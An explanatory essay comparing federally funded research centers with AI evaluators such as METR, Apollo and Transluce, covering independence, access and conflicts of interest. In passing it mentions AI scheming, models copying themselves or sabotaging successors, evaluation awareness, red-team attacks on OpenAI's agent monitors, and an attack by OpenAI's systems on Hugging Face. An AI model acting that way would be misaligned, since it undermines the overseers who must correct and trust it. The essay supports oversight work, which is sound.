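# How federally funded research centers kept or lost their independence, and what that means for AI evaluators

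## What the research centers and the AI evaluators are

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization funded by the US government and run by a private body, usually a university or another nonprofit but sometimes a company. The center serves a federal agency for years or decades and has access to government and company information that ordinary contractors do not see. In exchange, it accepts limits on its other business. Examples include Los Alamos National Laboratory and Project Air Force, the part of the RAND Corporation that advises the Air Force.

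Third-party AI evaluators, which are far newer than the research centers, are outside organizations that test an AI developer's models or review its safety claims. Like the centers, they ask others to trust their technical judgment because they are separate from the people whose work they judge. The centers have been in that position for about eighty years, working for agencies that funded them and sometimes disliked their findings, so their record is long enough to learn from.

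Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 centers and 12 sponsoring agencies for the Congressional Research Service. A sponsor pays for the work and usually sets the question. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 of the centers and the Department of Defense 10. In fiscal 2024 the centers carried out over $31 billion of federally funded research and development, which was 17% of the federal total, up from 5% in fiscal 1953.

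A center is distinct from its operator. RAND, a nonprofit corporation, runs four FFRDCs, and MITRE, another nonprofit, runs six. Federal rules require the operator to keep each center as an autonomous organization or a clearly separate unit. The Defense Department also lets only nonprofits operate its centers, according to *FFRDCs*, a primer by MITRE, one of the largest operators.

### Why the government created them

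Before the Second World War, the federal government bought little research, about $100 million a year according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Nearly all scientific talent was in universities and private industry. During the war, a new civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, oversaw about $500 million in research contracts, according to *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000). That effort produced radar, the proximity fuse and mass-produced penicillin. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, set up Los Alamos and several other laboratories that survive as federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

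When the war ended, most of the scientists wanted to return to their universities, but the military wanted to keep some of them. The Navy persuaded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to take on its group of about 80 scientists who studied operations such as the hunt for submarines. The Center for Naval Analyses descends from that group. The Army Air Forces decided to create their own group. At a conference in October 1945, their planners reasoned that civil service pay would not attract first-rate scientists, that few scientists would work directly under the military, and that no university would want such a secret project. In March 1946, they gave the work, called Project RAND, to the Douglas Aircraft Company under a $10 million contract. Project RAND became a separate nonprofit corporation in 1948.

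Independence was only one of the reasons for creating the centers. The Office of Technology Assessment lists seven, with attracting the best scientific minds first and "independent and unbiased analysis" third. Dale and Moy point out that the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb laboratories, could have absorbed their centers into the government. A principal reason they didn't was that most of the scientists preferred the freedom and the salaries of universities and industry. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee said the use of nonprofit contractors was, to a considerable extent, "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales."

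Federally funded research centers now serve as a model of disinterested advice, but they began in good part as a way to hire people. Separation from industry became a second reason for them only by about 1960. The Air Force was then buying missile and air defense systems too complex for its own staff to specify, and it wanted technical help from people who would not also be bidding to build them.

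### The three official kinds

The Defense Department sorts FFRDCs into three kinds, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list, uses the same scheme. Research and development laboratories, such as Lincoln Laboratory, invent and prototype technology. MIT has run Lincoln since 1951, and its first work was on air defense. Study and analysis centers, such as Project Air Force, advise an agency on policy, strategy and the choice between alternatives. Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency specify, choose and test complex systems that other companies build. The Aerospace Corporation has run one for the Air Force's missile and space programs since 1960.

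| Kind | Centers | Federally funded research and development, fiscal 2024 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | 26 | $27.1 billion | Lincoln Laboratory |
| Systems engineering and integration center | 5 | $3.3 billion | The Aerospace Corporation's center |
| Study and analysis center | 10 | $0.9 billion | Project Air Force |

The dollar figures are sums of the amounts Gallo lists for each center. The study centers and the systems engineering centers do most of the judging of other people's programs and products, which is the work closest to AI evaluation, but together they account for only about 13% of the spending. The labels are somewhat loose, though. For instance, MITRE's center for air traffic systems counts as a laboratory.

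### How the legal form took shape

The centers existed for two decades before anyone in government defined them. In April 1962 a committee under David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, published a review of federal research contracting, usually called the Bell Report. Dale and Moy credit it with recommending FFRDCs for complex technical programs, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which quotes it at length, found that the report dealt with the centers only in passing and made no recommendation about them. One of the report's main proposals was to raise federal salaries. The committee also observed that nonprofit organizations, "if strongly led," could offer "a degree of independence, both from Government and from the commercial market," and asked whether a corporation that gets all its income from the government is a private body at all.

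On November 1, 1967, the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated the science agencies, gave the centers their present name and a set of criteria. A center had to be a separate organization or unit, do its research under the government's direction, get at least 70% of its money from the government, and have a relationship with its sponsor of about five years or more. None of the criteria Gallo reports concerns independence or conflicts of interest.

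The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969 and fell to 39 by the mid-1970s, as the military services lost patience with some of them and campuses turned against military research. In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which oversees government purchasing, issued a policy letter with a fuller, stricter definition of a center. A center now had to disclose its affairs to its sponsor and operate in the public interest "free from organizational conflict of interest," meaning that neither its ownership nor its other business could give it a stake in its own findings. In 1990, 45 years after the Navy's contract with MIT, the government put a condensed version of the definition into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, and added the words "with objectivity and independence."

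The regulation leaves the details to a sponsoring agreement between the agency and the center, which sets out the center's purpose, the conditions for taking work from other agencies, and the terms for ending the relationship. The agreement typically runs for five years, and the agency must review the center before renewing it.

### Nonprofit contract laboratories

Battelle Memorial Institute, in Ohio, and SRI, which began as the Stanford Research Institute in California, are independent nonprofits that do studies for public and private clients without FFRDC status for that work. *Need For Improved Guidelines In Contracting For Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*, a 1969 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), distinguishes such institutes from sponsored nonprofits. It defines a sponsored nonprofit as one for which an agency has taken responsibility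 for providing enough work and revenue to keep its skills available. An independent institute has no such guarantee and competes with universities, companies and other nonprofits for contracts from many agencies and commercial firms.

Doing a lot of federal work does not turn a contract laboratory into an FFRDC. The Bell Report noted that institutes like SRI did most of their business with the federal government, and SRI supported an Army experimentation center in California from 1956, but the government never counted SRI as a federal research center. Observers at the time did not always distinguish between the two types. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’*, using figures for fiscal 1960, grouped SRI with Lincoln Laboratory as research centers associated with campuses.

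One organization can also do both kinds of work. Battelle operates Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department FFRDC that spent nearly $1.6 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024, and is still a contract laboratory itself. As the operator of an FFRDC, Battelle has a sponsor with a long-term commitment, but a contract client who dislikes one study can take the next one elsewhere.

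### The AI evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. For years it mainly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to whole research projects. It now also examines whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, which is more than Project Air Force spends in a year but far less than a national laboratory's budget.

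Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and why. In November 2026, OpenAI named Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with some of the access an employee has.

Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). Apollo began under the umbrella of a nonprofit, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research 2026). It has taken money from investors and is building a commercial product that monitors AI agents. To protect its mission, it reserved one of three board seats for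 a director independent of both the company and its funders. Later in 2026 it placed six evaluators with OpenAI for a four-month pilot.

Goodfire is also a company. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, so it can look for the causes of a model's behavior, while most evaluators measure the behavior itself.

The US and British governments each have an AI evaluator. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The British one is the AI Security Institute. Both were formerly called the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI still used that name in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects developers' answers to questions about their safety practices. OpenAI reported there that it had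 worked with both institutes, METR, Apollo and the testing firm Pattern Labs, and that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch.

The American center has been less stable than its host agency, NIST. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an issue of a newsletter on AI policy, reported in 2026 that Chris Fall was to become the center's new director. Neither government body is an FFRDC, though NIST sponsors one, run by MITRE, in the related field of cybersecurity.

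### Sponsor, evaluator and evaluated party

All of these arrangements have three roles: a sponsor that pays, an evaluator that judges, and an evaluated party whose product, program or claim is judged. One body can hold two roles at once.

When the Aerospace Corporation judged a manufacturer's missile work for the Air Force, the evaluator, the evaluated party and the sponsor were three different bodies. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Air Force wrote clauses into the manufacturers' contracts that gave Aerospace a right of access to their facilities, staff and information. A manufacturer could hardly refuse, because the sponsor was also its customer. But the separation was incomplete, because the missile was an Air Force program and bad news about the manufacturer could also be bad news for the officers in charge of the program.

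When RAND analyzed the B-70 bomber, the Air Force was both the sponsor and the party being evaluated, because it paid for the analysis and also wanted the airplane. RAND did not support the Air Force's position, which particularly annoyed some in the service. RAND had for years avoided the role that Aerospace later took on. As early as 1952, an Air Force study criticized RAND for refusing to take part in analyses that could lead to a contract for an industrial firm.

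The Institute for Defense Analyses was somewhere between the two. The Office of the Secretary of Defense set it up in 1956 to strengthen a group that assessed the rival claims the Army, Navy and Air Force made for their weapons. Its sponsor had authority over the services being assessed but belonged to the same department.

When an AI evaluator tests a developer's model, the developer is the evaluated party, but the sponsor varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams that apply their own methods to early versions of OpenAI's models. If the developer pays for such a test, it is both sponsor and evaluated party, and the evaluator's position is closer to RAND's with the B-70 than to Aerospace's with a missile contractor. If a government institute runs the test on its own budget, the state is both sponsor and evaluator.

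METR's sponsors are its donors, so the three roles are formally separate, but the developer still holds the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company supplied its most capable internal models, the raw text of the models' reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The Air Force, as a customer, had written access for Aerospace into companies' contracts. METR had no customer to do this, so it depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

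## Independence and the exchange of privileged access for restrictions

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see anything can still be independent of that company in other ways. People use "independence" to mean at least four things, and an organization can have some of them without the rest.

### Four senses of independence

Independence of method means an evaluator chooses its own tests and reaches its own conclusions. Independence of money means it does not rely on payment from anyone with a stake in the result. Independence of organization means it has its own management and staff, and no interested party owns or controls it. Independence of publication means it decides what its report contains and when to publish it.

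RAND depended on a military service to fund its work on the B-70 bomber, but its method was independent, as its disagreement with that service showed.

Transluce, which is examining OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior, is in nearly the opposite position. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it takes no payment from OpenAI for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, but it needs OpenAI's permission to see anything outside the agreed material. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

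Goodfire has stayed organizationally independent. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. But a separately owned company can still work to its client's agenda. The main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, who plan to use them to monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

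In its recent work at Anthropic, METR chose its own methods but wasn't fully free to publish what it found. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of it. The conclusions do seem to have been METR's own, because it was willing to differ with Anthropic in a companion piece, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There it agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

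In each of these senses, an organization can be independent of one party but not another. The Aerospace Corporation was independent of the missile manufacturers but not of the Air Force. A government AI institute that tests models on its own budget is likewise independent of the developers but not of the government, which may have its own reasons to want a particular answer. METR relies on its donors.

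Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as those who hold no equity in the developer they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. This definition covers only financial and organizational ties to the developer. Operational independence is hard to achieve for evaluators who work inside a company, because they use its models, computers and offices.

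### The exchange in Federal Acquisition Regulation 35.017

Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, federal research centers accept restrictions in exchange for privileged access. Gallo describes the terms.

Before an agency sets up a center, it must establish that neither the government nor existing contractors could meet the need as effectively. It must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's performance. Then it has to define the center's mission clearly and put controls on costs.

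The center may then receive access "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship," including access to employees, equipment, buildings, and sensitive and proprietary data from the government and its suppliers. The suppliers' data is especially sensitive because a company that builds satellites for the Air Force does not want competitors to see its designs and costs, and an ordinary contractor that advises the Air Force this year might bid against that company next year.

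In return, the center must be objective, independent and free from organizational conflicts of interest, and it must make full disclosure to its sponsor. The government wrote down these duties in 1984 and 1990. The center also may not use its privileged information, equipment or property to compete with private companies for federal research contracts. It can work for other agencies only where the private sector lacks the capability.

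The restrictions make the access acceptable to those who grant it. A supplier can show its designs to a center because the center will never bid against it. An agency can let a center's staff into its meetings because the center must tell the agency about its other work. The access makes the center's advice worth having, since an adviser who sees only a supplier's brochures can add little to them.

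The exchange protects a center's independence from industry far more than its independence from the government. The duty of objectivity protects the center's methods, and the rule on conflicts of interest protects its organizational independence. But the center has no financial independence, because it is designed to rely on federal support, and none of the duties Gallo lists concerns publication. The center must also disclose fully to its sponsor, so it has no privacy from the body that pays it and, in cases like the B-70, wants a certain answer.

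Agencies can also grant similar access on looser terms. The Defense Department sponsors 15 University Affiliated Research Centers, which, like FFRDCs, have long relationships with their sponsors and access to sensitive information. The department also expects them to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, but they have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for public and private contracts.

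In 2025 the government began to rewrite and shorten the whole regulation. Gallo's May 2026 account still cites section 35.017 for each of the duties described here, so the exchange appears to have survived. It is less clear whether the section's wording has changed.

### Why a long relationship is supposed to help

The regulation encourages agencies to keep their centers for a long time, and agencies can renew the five-year contracts repeatedly. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

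A long relationship with an agency gives a center the stability to recruit good people and the familiarity to answer the agency's questions quickly. The regulation also lists objectivity and independence among the things a long relationship helps maintain. That benefit is less obvious, because in most fields people treat a long relationship between a judge and an interested party as a warning sign.

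The argument for the rule is that a center with several years of funding ahead of it can give an unwelcome answer and expect to survive, whereas a firm has a reason not to disappoint the official from whom it must win its next contract. Experience also makes a center harder to mislead, because its staff remember what the agency and its suppliers promised last time.

The objection is that people become loyal to those they work with for decades. Staff who have spent their careers on an agency's missions may come to share its assumptions and give favorable answers without being pressed. Job security does not solve this problem and may make it worse.

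The security is also incomplete, because an agency unhappy with its center can decline to renew the whole contract. The arrangement probably protects a center better against a sponsor's annoyance over one report than against its lasting displeasure. RAND's position on the B-70 fits the hopeful view, but one case can't show how often other centers kept quiet.

### The access pledges of September 2026

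AI developers began to offer outsiders comparable access in September 2026. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the developer kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for the others. He cited a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

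On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, and he too spoke of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. His promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Companies also made a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, a signatory, describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. By that description, it requires much less than Amodei and Altman offered, because a company could partner with an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access. This difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new agreements with evaluators as a way of meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz finds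 that plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and that the agreements fall short of it.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that this is inadequate and cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence. In that case, the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

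Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three more general reasons. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public sees it. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to a warning. Third, a model that recognizes a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, so good behavior in a test may be weak evidence.

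Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation, but there is separate evidence for the point about companies. In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, finished three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. These were flaws in the monitoring, so a tester who had only the finished model could not have found them.

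Another worry is that outside evaluators may gain access and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

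METR's work at Anthropic shows that the worry is reasonable. To find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, METR interviewed about fifteen people there and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. But it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

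Much of that uncertainty came from the choice of method. METR estimated 1.9 times from Anthropic's own index of test scores, but other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too, so an evaluator with an employee's access is left with the same uncertainty.

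This doesn't refute Apollo's argument, since an outsider without access would have known even less. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) doesn't claim that access is enough, and warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Apollo proposes that a developer first make specific claims about safety, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This at least settles in advance what the access is meant to help establish.

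### What the evaluators can see, and for how long

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis.

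OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded evaluators are narrower, and each covers a different subject. OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research is to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved partway through training. It also promised relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, and conversations with researchers who could explain them.

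METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR agreed on the run and the resources, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments within those limits. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, the shortest of the pilots with a published length. Its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They also have access to selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce said this was "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a fuller assessment in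 early 2027 but have not settled the details.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Duration | Who grants the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research center | Government and supplier data, staff and facilities | Up to five years, renewable | The sponsoring agency |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | "Ongoing," under Amodei's pledge | Anthropic |
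| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring data and staff | Four months | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | OpenAI |

The number of evaluators is a poor guide to how much they can examine. METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. If all six of Apollo's evaluators work full time, they will put in about four times as much. But Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety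 group, think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Much of the criticism concerns evaluators' limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees matter because they can tell an evaluator what it has missed. An evaluator that sees only the documents it requests cannot easily tell that it requested the wrong ones.

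OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are most relevant to its important safety claims. That is a fair defense of a first pilot, but evaluators still don't have the access an employee has, because an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without involving the company first.

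The short pilots also lack the advantage that federal rules expect from a long relationship. An evaluator that has six weeks of access and hopes for a larger project next year is in much the same position as a contract laboratory that wants another study. It takes no fee, but it values access, which the company can withhold. Nothing suggests that this has softened Transluce's or Apollo's judgment so far. Both have publicly criticized the access they were given or noted its limits, even though the host company decides whether they return.

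### Who can end the access, and what law stands behind it

Federal agencies can also end their relationships with research centers. But a manufacturer that disliked Aerospace's findings could not remove Aerospace's engineers, because the Air Force had given them access. The AI evaluators, by contrast, get their access from the company they are judging.

METR acknowledged during its risk assessment of early 2026 that any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason. In September, before the new access began, Gyges argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have over it. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and rejected the comparison with bank supervisors. Bank supervisors work for a government with legal power over the bank, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

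The agreements with OpenAI include a way to settle disputes. If Transluce objects to a limit on access or a redaction, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to the company's executives. It can also take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. An appeal to this committee is better than one to the managers whose work is under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure, and Transluce's published terms include no appeal to a regulator or other outside body.

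Instead of legal power, the evaluators have the right to complain in public. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement. A company that narrows an evaluation can therefore expect the public to hear about it. By early December, this had happened in Apollo's case, but there was no report that OpenAI had widened the access in response.

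In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers science and business, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company's rate of progress. Anthropic refused on December 4, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers if it became public. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this justified keeping the material unpublished but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A federal research center has to disclose its activities in full to the public agency that sponsors it, but METR got its access from Anthropic, and the parliamentary committee had to ask the company for the material.

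## Organizational conflicts of interest

An engine maker that evaluates a rival's engine for the Air Force has an organizational conflict of interest because its other business gives it a stake in the result, even if all its engineers are scrupulous. A personal conflict comes from an employee's finances, activities or relationships, according to a George Washington University blog on procurement law.

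An employee with a personal conflict of interest can hand the work to a colleague. This doesn't help when the whole organization has the conflict, because every colleague works for the same owner. The US government has therefore tended to deal with organizational conflicts by changing who owns the adviser or restricting what it may sell.

### The three forms in procurement law

Procurement lawyers recognize three forms of organizational conflict. The Department of Defense has traced them to a 1995 decision by the General Accounting Office, which rules on protests from companies that lose federal contracts. Congress named all three in a 2022 statute and told the government to define them. *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), published in the Federal Register, proposed definitions.

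| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A company's government work lets it shape the requirements or scoring for another contract | A company helps write the specifications for a computer system, then bids to supply it |
| Impaired objectivity | A company has an interest that may keep it from giving the government impartial advice | A company reviews its own products, or a competitor's, for government approval |
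| Unequal access to information | A company has useful information from the government that other bidders lack | A company helping to close out old contracts sees a rival's confidential data, then bids against it |

The definitions are still a proposal. The government left the definitions for a separate process when it revised neighboring rules in 2025, according to the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The rules in force in March 2026, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*, rest on two broader principles. A contractor should not have conflicting roles that might bias its judgment and should not gain an unfair competitive advantage.

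Each form of conflict calls for a different remedy. A company can deal with unequal access to information by setting up a firewall, which puts the people who have seen the information on a separate staff with its own offices and computer systems. To prevent biased ground rules, the government can bar whoever wrote the specifications from the contract that follows, usually for a limited time.

Impaired objectivity is the conflict that matters most for evaluators and the hardest to fix. A firewall can stop information from passing between two parts of a company, but the people doing the evaluation still know what the other part sells. The 2025 proposal would let a contracting official accept this kind of conflict if the risk to the work is low.

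### Project RAND and Douglas Aircraft

The cases that shaped federal practice predate the terms now used for organizational conflicts of interest. In 1946, the Army Air Forces placed Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and assigned RAND to recommend methods and equipment for intercontinental warfare. The Army Air Forces also bought airplanes from Douglas and its competitors.

The decision to house RAND at Douglas Aircraft owed much to a friendship between Donald Douglas and General Hap Arnold, who commanded the air forces and whose son had married Douglas's daughter. The government expected all the manufacturers to take part in RAND's work, and RAND gave subcontracts to Boeing and Northrop. But Douglas's competitors were suspicious of the project, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and people in the industry worried about a conflict of interest.

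Douglas wanted to get rid of RAND too, because it believed that the government, in trying to look even-handed, had denied it contracts it would otherwise have won. So in 1948 RAND became a separate nonprofit corporation with its own board and initial funding from the Ford Foundation. Its staff of about 300 moved over from Douglas. The suspicion that RAND had favored Douglas's airplanes was enough to justify the separation without proof, because it was hurting both RAND and Douglas.

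The Air Force made a similar mistake less than ten years later. One of its planning offices relied on a small company, Corvey Engineering, for technical evaluations of new weapons. Melpar, a manufacturer that sold test equipment to the Defense Department, bought Corvey and in September 1957 won a contract to run a Scientific Analysis Office with Corvey's people. Melpar tried to keep the analysts physically and organizationally apart from the rest of the company, but this didn't satisfy other manufacturers or the Air Force's research command. In July 1958, RAND helped move the core staff into a new nonprofit, Analytic Services.

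### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

The same problem arose on a larger scale in the missile program. In 1954 the Air Force hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation to do the systems engineering for its first intercontinental missile, which meant working out how the parts would fit together and overseeing the companies that made them. The contract barred Ramo-Wooldridge from supplying hardware, and the Air Force gave it access to government plans and the manufacturers' confidential data.

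But the ban did not cover Thompson Products, the car and aircraft supplier that had financed Ramo-Wooldridge. Thompson could seek hardware work while the company it backed directed Thompson's competitors. In 1958 the two merged to form TRW, and the missile advisory group became a wholly owned subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories.

Committees in both houses of Congress investigated. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning the subsidiary into a nonprofit like RAND, but TRW did not want to give it up. The Air Force instead asked a group of private citizens to organize a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which was founded on June 3, 1960. About three-quarters of its staff came from the TRW subsidiary, so the Air Force kept many of the same engineers under a different owner. Aerospace also bought its first buildings from the subsidiary and hired it as a subcontractor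 until Aerospace could take over the work.

As an adviser, the Aerospace Corporation needed manufacturers to trust it with their secrets. Jensen explained in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* that aerospace companies protected much of their unpatented knowledge by keeping it from competitors. Some also withheld it from the government because they feared officials would use it to invite rival bids. To get access, Aerospace promised to guard a manufacturer's data as carefully as its own, though it would give the data to the government if required. Manufacturers that wanted more protection could negotiate a special contract.

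Jensen, Aerospace's general counsel, argued that a nonprofit adviser "poses no threat to industry" because it could not pay dividends and would risk its tax exemption if it went into commercial business. Not everyone in industry agreed. On June 2, 1960, the day before Aerospace's founding, the Congressional Record carried a complaint that the research centers were nationalized industry, competing with private companies while receiving subsidies and paying no tax.

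### From the cases to general rules

In 1963 the Defense Department issued general rules on organizational conflicts of interest. The CIA's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (1963) includes a copy. Under the first rule, a company that does the systems engineering for a system without taking overall responsibility for building it may not later supply that system or its major components, or work for a supplier of them.

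The department cited the Bell Report of 1962 as its inspiration and did not mention Ramo-Wooldridge, so it is uncertain how much the missile case shaped the rules. But the rules defined "contractor" to include a company's affiliates, which would have closed the gap that left Thompson Products free to sell hardware.

Much of the 1963 text is still in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, including the example of a company that advises the Navy on a submarine's power plant. The company may not supply the turbines or propellers, but it may sell the Navy the submarine's navigation equipment. The ban covers only the system the company advises on, and it must end on a set date or after a specified event.

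The department applied the rules to nonprofits as well as companies, and hoped they would make the government less likely to need new nonprofits. If a company could avoid a conflict by promising not to sell one system, the government would not have to create a nonprofit each time it wanted an impartial adviser.

*Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.*, the 1995 decision on the three forms of conflict, shows a weakness in relying on such promises. An office that ran health coverage for military families had used a company to help evaluate bids, although an affiliate of that company had an interest in the outcome. The two affiliates had cut off communication, and the employees who did the evaluation had no direct financial interest. The decision held that these facts did not adequately reduce the conflict.

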